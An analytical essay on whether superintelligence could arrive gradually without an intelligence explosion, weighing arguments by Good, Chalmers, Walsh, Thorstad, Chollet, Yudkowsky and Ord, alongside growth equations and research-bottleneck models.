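# Superintelligence without an intelligence explosion: the case that it could arrive slowly

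## What an intelligence explosion is, and what its critics deny

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, which design better ones still, and machine ability rises far past the human level in a short time. The result would be superintelligence, a system or group of systems far more capable than the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Many writers call the event "the singularity". The idea has drawn criticism for decades, including from AI researchers who doubt that AI can improve itself at a runaway pace.

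Some of these critics still expect superintelligence. They think ordinary research will produce it, as it does most technology, over decades or perhaps much longer. Whether the usual objections to an intelligence explosion also rule out this slower arrival depends on which part of the explosion argument each objection applies to.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument in one short paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He left one step unstated, the fourth below, which the philosopher David Chalmers later filled in in *The Singularity* (2010).

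1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could do the same in its turn, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

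Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". He also thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage.

The argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone. Good offered only a guess about how to get that far. He thought a machine with ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money, but that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

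The 1965 paper doesn't quantify "explosion" either. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had described an "explosive" development in science once machines could design their successors. A note defines the word as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. He pictured medicine making giant strides every month, which is very fast by historical standards but much slower than the overnight transformations in some later accounts.

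### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument on three premises, so that anyone who rejects it has to say which one is false. The premises lead up through three levels of intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, more commonly called human-level AI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

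| Premise | What it asserts | Timing | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Human-level AI will exist | "Before long": within centuries | Brain emulation; the example of evolution |
| Extension | Human-level AI will lead to AI+ | "Soon after": within decades | Engineers can usually extend a working method |
| Amplification | AI+ will lead to AI++ | "Soon after": within decades | Better designers build better designers |

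Each premise includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build them.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. He bases the extension premise on experience with software. Programmers can improve almost any program they have written, and a learning algorithm that reaches the human level will probably have room for improvement as well. He concedes that brain emulation is an exception, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it smarter.

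The amplification premise repeats Good's argument and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation can build a successor δ times as intelligent as itself, with δ greater than 1. After n generations, intelligence is δⁿ times its starting level, so reaching a multiple M takes log M / log δ generations. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last and superintelligence means a hundredfold gain, 49 generations are enough, and the thesis has to hold only for those 49. Chalmers admits that all this presupposes a sensible scale of intelligence, since a change of scale can make exponential growth linear.

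That calculation doesn't include the generation time, which is how long one system needs to produce its improved successor. 49 generations would take about four years at a month each, but 490 years at ten years each. Chalmers recognized that his induction from AI+ to AI++ leads to superintelligence without giving a date, so to support "soon after" he added the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

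Chalmers calls the extreme case of the hardware premise a speed explosion. If artificial designers double the speed of computers in every two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The whole infinite series would fit into four years if physical limits didn't stop it first. He treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

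Chalmers defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, although he allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive. Once it exists, he allows decades for each remaining step, and he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries, he defines the singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence and continues to defend it. Defenders of slow arrival, meaning superintelligence reached over decades or centuries without a runaway acceleration, can still use his amplification argument if they leave out the premise about hardware.

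### Three claims inside one story

The explosion story combines three claims:

- **Possibility:** superintelligence can exist, and someone could build it.
- **Mechanism:** AI that improves AI will produce it.
- **Speed:** it will come fast.

The mechanism claim implies the possibility claim, because nothing can produce what cannot exist. So does the speed claim. The implications do not run the other way, and for that reason the following argument fails:

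> If there is an intelligence explosion, there will be superintelligence.
> There will be no intelligence explosion.
> Therefore there will be no superintelligence.

An intelligence explosion is only one way to reach superintelligence. Someone who denies that progress would be fast can still expect AI to get there by improving AI over 49 slow generations. Someone who also denies that superintelligence would come from AI improving AI can still expect human researchers to build it themselves.

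Showing that superintelligence is possible does not show that it will arrive. The psychologist Steven Pinker once listed domed cities and mile-high buildings among the futures imagined in his childhood that never came. Domed cities are physically possible, but nobody has had enough reason to build one. The prediction that superintelligence will arrive needs at least one more premise, that people or machines will keep working on an approach that can lead to it for as long as that approach takes. Chalmers fills this gap with his clause about defeaters. He assumes that systems that can build more intelligent systems will do so if they have the motive and nothing prevents them. Anyone who argues for slow arrival needs a similar premise, and has to argue that it holds over a much longer period.

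### Critics who deny the speed and keep the superintelligence

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) treats the singularity and superhuman AI as separate predictions. He defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, and he gives half a dozen reasons to think this improbable. But he adds, "I am not predicting that AI will fail to achieve super-human intelligence." He expected AI to do so in 30 or 40 years, and said many of his colleagues did too.

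Walsh disputes the mechanism of an intelligence explosion as well as its speed. He accuses advocates of the singularity of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to improve one's ability to do it, and he considers this one of the strongest arguments against the singularity. He observed in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but that this had not improved their learning algorithms, which people had improved with effort. Humans also find it far easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general. He concludes that researchers may have to program much of superhuman AI "painfully" themselves.

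Walsh expected superhuman AI by the middle of this century without an intelligence explosion, while Chalmers allows that centuries could pass before an explosion starts. When superhuman AI will arrive and how quickly AI will improve are separate questions, so a distant date doesn't show that its author expects slow improvement.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a narrower objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He divides the hypothesis into three components: a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), a period of accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the growth. He is right that an explosion requires a great deal of it. Even exponential growth can be too slow. At 2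 percent a year, a thousandfold gain in intelligence takes almost 350 years. The models that do produce an explosion are mostly hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises, so that intelligence approaches infinity at a fixed date. In one that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad uses the figure of 2 percent annual growth to argue against an intelligence explosion. The same figure also describes a slow arrival of superintelligence, since growth at that rate gives a thousandfold gain in under four centuries without an explosion. Growth would have to last that long, however, and Thorstad warns that fast growth tends to flatten out, as world population growth is now doing.

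Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, also rejects the speed claim but still expects superhuman AI. According to The Decoder's *Here's how we get to superhuman AI, according to Meta's Yann LeCun*, he expects a gradual process in several phases, beginning with systems that learn how the world works much as baby animals do. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

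In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that superintelligence will arrive at all, partly because the smarter creatures we can observe show no clear tendency to make themselves smarter still. He agrees with his fellow economist Robin Hanson that if it did come, it would come gradually and in many places at once. Caplan and LeCun therefore agree about the pace but disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive.

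### Rate arguments and ceiling arguments

If sound, a rate argument shows that there is a limit on how fast AI can improve, and a ceiling argument shows that AI cannot pass some level however long it has. Only a ceiling argument can directly contradict the claim that superintelligence could arrive slowly, and it does so only if the ceiling is below superintelligence.

Both objections were in print by 1962. In an essay that year, Good himself raised the possibility of a "ceiling" that would leave machines useful for retrieving information and writing uninspired music and poetry, but not much more, though he thought this unlikely. An associate editor of the volume added a note to the essay making what amounts to a rate argument, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them.

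A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, gives a simple example of a rate argument. Suppose more intelligent machines are better at improving machines, but with such steeply diminishing returns that the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T log T. Between time 100 and time 1,000, it rises about fifteenfold, compared with tenfold for linear growth. The machines never stop improving themselves, but their progress is too slow to be called an explosion.

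Walsh gives an example of self-improvement with a ceiling. A system starts at 1 and gains a half in the first generation, a quarter in the next, then an eighth, with each gain half the one before. It can keep improving itself forever and never get beyond 2.

Walsh calls that example "diminishing returns", but the same phrase describes the Princeton case, so readers can't tell from the label which kind of argument a critic is making. Critics also make both kinds together. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a 2011 list of objections with replies, quotes the technologist Jeff Hawkins saying that intelligent machines will need training in each domain of expertise, which takes time, and also that there are limits to how big and fast computers can run. His point about training is a rate argument and bears only on the pace. His point about limits is a ceiling argument, which can count against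 superintelligence only once someone says how high the ceiling is. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near a limit, or that the limit is far above us. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum. That seems right, but it is a judgment of plausibility and doesn't establish how high the ceiling is.

Slow enough improvement can weaken the case for an intelligence explosion almost as much as a ceiling would. If the gains in Walsh's series were instead a half, a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on, there would be no ceiling, and the system would pass 2 in its third generation. But it would need more than 12,000 generations to reach 10, which at one a month would take a little over a thousand years.

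## How progress continues when each improvement is harder than the last

If each improvement in AI costs more effort than the last, progress may slow down without ever ending, or it may stall below some fixed level. The outcome depends on how steeply the cost rises. One short equation covers much of the range:

> dA/dt = kA^r

A is AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. The philosopher Toby Ord analyzes the equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

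When r is 1, capability grows exponentially, in proportion to its own level. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A goes to infinity at a finite date. Between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. At 0 growth is linear, and below 0 it is slower still. In proportional terms, improvement gets harder whenever r is less than 1, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

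Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and superintelligence means reaching 1,000. If k is 0.05 a year, capability at first grows at 5 percent a year, whatever the value of r.

| r | Shape of growth | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Years to reach 1,000 at k = 0.05 | Years at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 0.71 times | 39 | 3.9 |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | 138 | 13.8 |
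| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 times | 1,225 | 122 |
| 0 | Linear | 2 times | 19,980 | 1,998 |

None of these curves has a ceiling. At r = 0.5, the growth rate falls from 5 percent a year at the start to 0.16 percent at the end, but the amount gained each year grows 32-fold. Even at r = −1, where equal absolute gains also get harder, A reaches 1,000 after about ten million years. The curve for r = 1.5 becomes infinite in year 40. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects that to happen, and treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

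Raising k tenfold cuts every time in the table to a tenth. Quadratic growth at the faster pace takes 122 years, less than exponential growth takes at the slower one. So showing that progress will be slower than exponential doesn't show that it will be slow. Ord makes a similar point about AI that speeds up research without changing the shape of the curve. If the speed-up is tenfold, each year brings a decade of progress at the old pace.

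The capability measure A has no agreed scale. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even if they could rank every AI system from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide what number to give each one. In Ord's example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds that one player beats another. On that measure, the programs have improved exponentially.

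Changing the scale therefore changes r but not the date when a particular system is built, so asking when AI will match a definite standard doesn't require an agreed scale. But the table's target of 1,000 means nothing until someone says which real systems belong at 1 and at 1,000.

Whether growth looks unlimited also depends on the scale. As the share of tasks a machine gets right rises to 100 percent, its average time between failures can rise to infinity. Ord therefore warns against reading much into unlimited growth on a narrow measure, since a system could become perfectly reliable at a set of tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

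### McDermott's shrinking steps

Progress reaches a ceiling only if the gains shrink faster than any power of A allows. In Walsh's example, where each gain is half the one before, a system that starts at 1 never gets past 2. In a similar case from Chalmers, a 10 percent increase in intelligence yields only 5 percent at the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Together, these gains never raise intelligence more than about 21 percent above where it began.

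A critic who says that gains halve has to specify whether they halve with each generation, as in both examples, or with something else, such as each unit of capability gained. Suppose capability grows by 0.05 a year at A = 1, and this rate halves with each unit gained. Capability then grows as the logarithm of time. It has no ceiling, but it takes about 14,700 years to reach 10 and some 15 million to reach 20, which is hardly better than a ceiling for anyone planning on a human timescale.

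The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's induction from AI+ to superintelligence. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, McDermott argued that a series of increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". He is right about the mathematics, because each machine can be smarter than the one that built it without the series ever reaching superintelligence.

Chalmers replied that his definitions already rule out such a series, because a system counts as the next in the sequence only if it exceeds its creator by at least a minimum step, δ. If δ is a ratio, as in the calculation that gave 49 generations, enough steps will reach superintelligence.

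That answers McDermott's formal point, but the definition doesn't show that machines can take the step. If gains halve at every generation, eventually no system can build a successor δ better than itself, and the sequence stops. Chalmers accepts that a critic can still deny that each system will have a successor. He supports that premise with the proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. He calls this the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

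McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that his argument relies on extendible methods only to take AI from the human level to somewhat above it, and a small extension is enough for that. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. He also thinks designers can jump straight to a promising region of possible minds instead of reaching it through small improvements, which makes them less likely to get stuck on a design that no small change can improve.

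Chalmers argues only briefly for the proportionality thesis. He thinks 10 percent gains in intelligence-related capacities would lead to so many breakthroughs that the next generation would gain more than 10 percent. He compares Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability to design things was relatively small, he says, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

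Thorstad has two replies. First, the Turing example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and one point on a curve cannot show that the curve keeps its slope through many rounds of self-improvement. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with little evidence, though they don't show it to be false.

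Chalmers reports a parody that illustrates the gap in the argument for an intelligence explosion. A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley pointed out that teaching teachers is a kind of teaching. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could therefore train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the brain's limited capacity may lead to diminishing returns. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can answer that AI design is different, but they then need to explain why.

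Superintelligence could still arrive slowly if the proportionality thesis is false. If r = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so a system with a fixed number of years to work will eventually fall short of the minimum step. The system will still achieve that step if it has more time, or several successors will achieve it through smaller gains that add up. Extra time or more successors won't help if the gains halve with every generation.

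Chalmers also has a fallback argument in case AI designs stop improving. McDermott allowed that AI could somewhat exceed the human level. Chalmers asks what hundreds of such systems could do at very high speed, and imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks such a being would come close to superintelligence even if its underlying design could not get any better.

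### The supply of researchers

The growth equation leaves out the people or machines doing the research. The economist Charles Jones put them in with an equation he published in 1995, which Ord identifies as the starting point of several recent models of AI self-improvement:

> dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. This δ is not Chalmers's minimum step. The exponent λ is at most 1. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β is greater than 0 and measures how much harder new ideas are to find as A rises.

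Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If research labor grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn. If capability grows at a rate g, A^β grows at βg. Steady growth therefore requires g = λn/β. Capability can keep growing exponentially even if ideas never stop getting harder to find, as long as research labor also grows exponentially.

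If λ = 0.75 and β = 1.5, for example, and research labor grows at 4 percent a year, then capability grows at 2 percent a year and takes about 345 years to increase a thousandfold. Over that time the research workforce has to become a million times larger, which is not possible with human researchers alone.

If labor stays constant instead, the equation reduces to the simpler one, with r equal to 1−β. Capability eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β), so its growth slows but it never reaches a ceiling. With the same values and the same initial growth of 2 percent a year, a constant workforce would take more than a million years to achieve the thousandfold gain. A case for slow arrival that relies on steady work by a fixed number of people therefore only works if β is much smaller than this.

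AI could supply the missing labor. Ord describes models in which AI does research as well as people do and A stands for its computational efficiency. AI labor then equals A multiplied by the available computing power, so every gain in efficiency adds research labor. With computing power held constant, the exponent on A becomes 1+λ−β. Growth is explosive if λ is greater than β, because the added labor then more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

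In the illustration above, λ is half of β, so there is no explosion. The new exponent is 0.25, and the thousandfold gain takes about 11,800 years, which is far less than with a constant workforce but far too long for most forecasts. If β were 0.5 instead, the exponent would be 1.25 and growth would be hyperbolic. Starting from 2 percent a year, a thousandfold gain would still take about 164 years, so even explosive growth can take a long time to produce large gains if it starts slowly.

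One weakness of these models, which Ord acknowledges, is that they describe a growing quantity of AI labor at a given level of ability. That is an explosion of efficiency, not directly of intelligence. He doubts that unlimited computing power would make present designs good at work that has no clear procedure for scoring its quality.

People also disagree about how much research a large number of AI copies would do. Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author wrote *Rebooting the Singularity* as a reply to recent skeptics. In an online discussion of the paper, the co-author argued that copies of an imagined talented engineer called Ava would compare well with new hires, because a company that keeps hiring has to take weaker and weaker candidates. A commenter agreed about the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. This disagreement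 is about the value of λ in the research equation. A low λ would slow the feedback but would not by itself create a ceiling.

The evidence is mixed on whether feedback would outpace diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that it could if AI automates AI research. One estimate, which came up in the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, is for software that does linear programming, a common method of optimization. Its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, where any value above 1 means feedback outpaces diminishing returns. That range is compatible with both an explosion and a long slowdown.

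### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and each catch takes longer than the last. He gives three examples of research that has become harder in this way.

New drug approvals in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, developed countries raised their research spending by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept to Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, only by putting far more labor and money into research.

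Costs rose in all three fields, but the pace of progress differed. Drug companies kept finding drugs at more than forty times the cost, so the number they found depended on how much they were willing to spend. Extra spending sustained growth in chips for more than four decades, while growth in agriculture slowed despite it. None of the three shows a field reaching a limit within the period measured.

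The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they first appear. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 7 percent a year, while hardware capacity doubled every two years, or about 35 percent a year in continuous growth. That makes λ about five times as large as β in the research equation, so each doubling of capacity needed only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If each doubling also doubled the AI labor working on the next, labor would grow much faster than the problem's difficulty, and progress would accelerate.

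This calculation assumes that twice the hardware means twice the useful research, and Thorstad argues separately against this assumption. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought linear improvements at best. Ord's point about Elo ratings weakens the evidence from chess and Go, since a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in playing strength, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the other three fields.

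Thorstad grants that AI researchers might partly escape diminishing returns. One reason research slows down is that people have to master more and more knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But he thinks the main difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so better researchers would also use up the easy discoveries first. He adds that diminishing returns may not matter much for modest advances beyond present knowledge, but that even a mild effect becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles.

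The last point supports a slower pace but doesn't show that progress must end. Thorstad uses his evidence against the claim that growth will accelerate for a long time, and he says explicitly that his reasons do not make a singularity physically impossible. Someone who expects superintelligence after several centuries of costly research can accept all three of his examples. But the examples raise a problem for that person, because if each step costs more, somebody has to keep paying, and the drug figures show how quickly the cost can grow.

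### Chollet's friction

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, argues in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that the whole surrounding system holds self-improvement back. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet thinks self-improving systems are already everywhere. Better manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, larger empires have more soldiers to expand with, and richer investors have more money to invest. But he argues that such systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", and that they usually grow linearly or along an S-shaped curve that flattens out.

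His explanation is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, a point he also makes in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. In his essay, he adds that smarter parts are harder to coordinate, that researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields as knowledge grows, and that growth triggers some processes that counteract it. His main example is science. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics is not moving much faster now than in 1920.

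Yudkowsky replies that the growth of world economic output refutes the general claim. The economy depends on many inputs, and its exponential growth shows that people have either kept each one growing or found a way around it. He broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent history of science, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified agent. An AI also does not have to restart its education with every generation, as people do, because it can copy what it knows.

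The economic record shows that exponential growth can continue despite friction, but not that it will in AI. Population and capital grew along with the economy, and the research equation predicts steady exponential growth under those conditions even when ideas are getting harder to find. AI research might not have a similar supply of new labor.

Chollet and Yudkowsky may also be measuring the same history on different scales. Chollet compares the importance of discoveries across half-centuries, while Yudkowsky counts economic output. If the importance of a body of knowledge rises with the logarithm of what it enables people to produce, science can advance linearly while the economy grows exponentially. Without an agreed scale, a prediction of linear progress is little help in judging how much will change.

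Linear progress does not have to be slow either. The linear case in the table takes almost 20,000 years because it adds only 0.05 a year. At 5 a year, it would take 200 years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a recent version of the friction argument, predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but it also predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within the next few years. It disputes the assumption that a loop of self-improvement can keep running without losing efficiency.

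Chollet's S-shaped curve, by contrast, flattens out at a ceiling. Friction produces a ceiling only if it grows until it cancels every further gain, and the examples of science and the economy do not show that happening. Chollet doesn't seem to think the ceiling is low. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he writes that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI, and he describes such systems as the collective work of centuries. But he denies that these systems could then build something greater than themselves on their own. His friction argument is therefore mainly about the rate of progress, and its strength depends on how quickly friction grows, which he does not measure.

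Yudkowsky warns against the opposite error of treating a limited process as harmless. A supernova is not infinitely hot, he says, but a fireproof suit won't help anyone standing near it. His warning applies to an explosion that ends at some high level. It gives no reason to expect AI to reach that level quickly, but it does mean a critic who has found a limit still has to say where it lies.

### A floor under the generation time

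In the equations so far, capability feeds back into its own growth continuously. But AI development moves in steps that can each last months or years, because researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. When they are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps.

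The change matters a great deal for growth that heads to infinity. With r = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, the continuous equation gives an infinite A after one unit of time. In steps, each generation adds the square of its own capability, so A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A is finite after every step. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can fit in before any given date, so A is still finite on that date.

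Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold. Infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition, and their gains must add up without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

Two of his examples show that a mathematical singularity depends almost entirely on how quickly the generations get shorter, rather than on how much each one increases A. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even when each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year instead, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even when the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

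Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else about the system changes. Better methods for training a model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

A minimum generation time does not by itself make progress slow. In Chalmers's speed explosion, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If no doubling can take less than a month, the singularity disappears, but computers are still a thousand times faster after less than four and a half years. The same gain takes 11 years if the minimum is one year per doubling, and a century if it is ten years.

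Whether Ord's result supports the case for slow arrival therefore depends on how long the minimum generation time is. The size of the gain in each generation matters too. Once the generation time stops falling, a fixed gain per generation gives linear growth, a fixed percentage gain gives exponential growth, and a rising percentage gain gives faster-than-exponential growth. Ord finds a fixed percentage gain quite plausible. In that case, capability would grow exponentially at a human pace at first, accelerate as AI shortened the generations, return to exponential growth at a faster, machine-speed rate, and eventually level off near some limit.

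Early data could not settle which path AI is on. Ord points out that capability growing by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on would never reach a singularity, though many readers of the economic models would expect one. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of growth, and rapid growth later can make up for slow growth now. He therefore treats returns measured over a limited range as only weak evidence about an explosion. The same caution applies to the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, which covers 43 years of one technology.

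## What happens when AI automates only part of AI research

The growth models that produce an explosion assume that AI can do all the work of AI research. So far it does only some of it. To build a better system, a laboratory needs ideas for new methods, code to implement them, experiments to test them, and evaluations of the finished model, as well as chips and training data. AI has taken on this work piece by piece. Ord's examples in his Forethought paper include AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By 2026 AI was also helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

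When AI speeds up some of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Let p be the share of working time that AI automates, and s the factor by which it speeds up that share:

> speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI can now do 90 days of that work 100 times faster. People still need 10 days for their part and AI needs 0.9 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never run more than 10 times faster.

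| Share automated (p) | Speed-up at s = 10 | Speed-up at s = 100 | Limit, however fast AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

The limit applies only to the speed of research, so it leaves open how capable AI can become. A ninefold speed-up is also large enough that, if it lasted throughout, it would cut the 138 years that exponential growth needed in the earlier table to about 15.

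The formula assumes that every project needs each kind of work in fixed proportions, but in practice researchers can vary the mix somewhat. If code becomes almost free, they can write ten versions of a program and keep the best, instead of thinking for a week about which one to write. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, no amount of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The higher σ is, the more easily one input can replace another.

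In a model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI labor is unlimited but can do only a share α of research tasks, and people do the rest. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, research capacity can rise to at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times its original level. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the limit is 10 at σ = 0, which matches the bottleneck formula 1/(1−α), and 100 at σ = 0.5.

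### Researchers and computing power

A laboratory that adds thousands of automated researchers still has the same number of chips to run their experiments. The researchers can save some computing power by designing experiments more carefully or dropping weak ideas before testing them. But if a method can only be tested by training a large model with it, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

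Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a standard production function from economics:

> F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for research, L is research labor, and γ is the weight given to computing power. Suppose γ is 0.5, K and L both start at 1, and AI then adds labor while the number of chips stays the same.

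| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the labor | Research effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu replace labor with F in the research equation. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to be greater than β. If σ is below 1, research effort has a maximum, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

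The estimate of σ is based on how laboratories reacted to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a laboratory responds by shifting heavily toward computing power, it is treating computing power and researchers as substitutes. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and computing prices from chip rental costs.

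The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, depends on how computing power is measured. Counting raw computation gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and computing power good substitutes. Counting the experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. The two estimates differ because models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages, even though a unit of computation became cheaper.

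Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. The second has a more serious problem because they had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a laboratory can run, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed.

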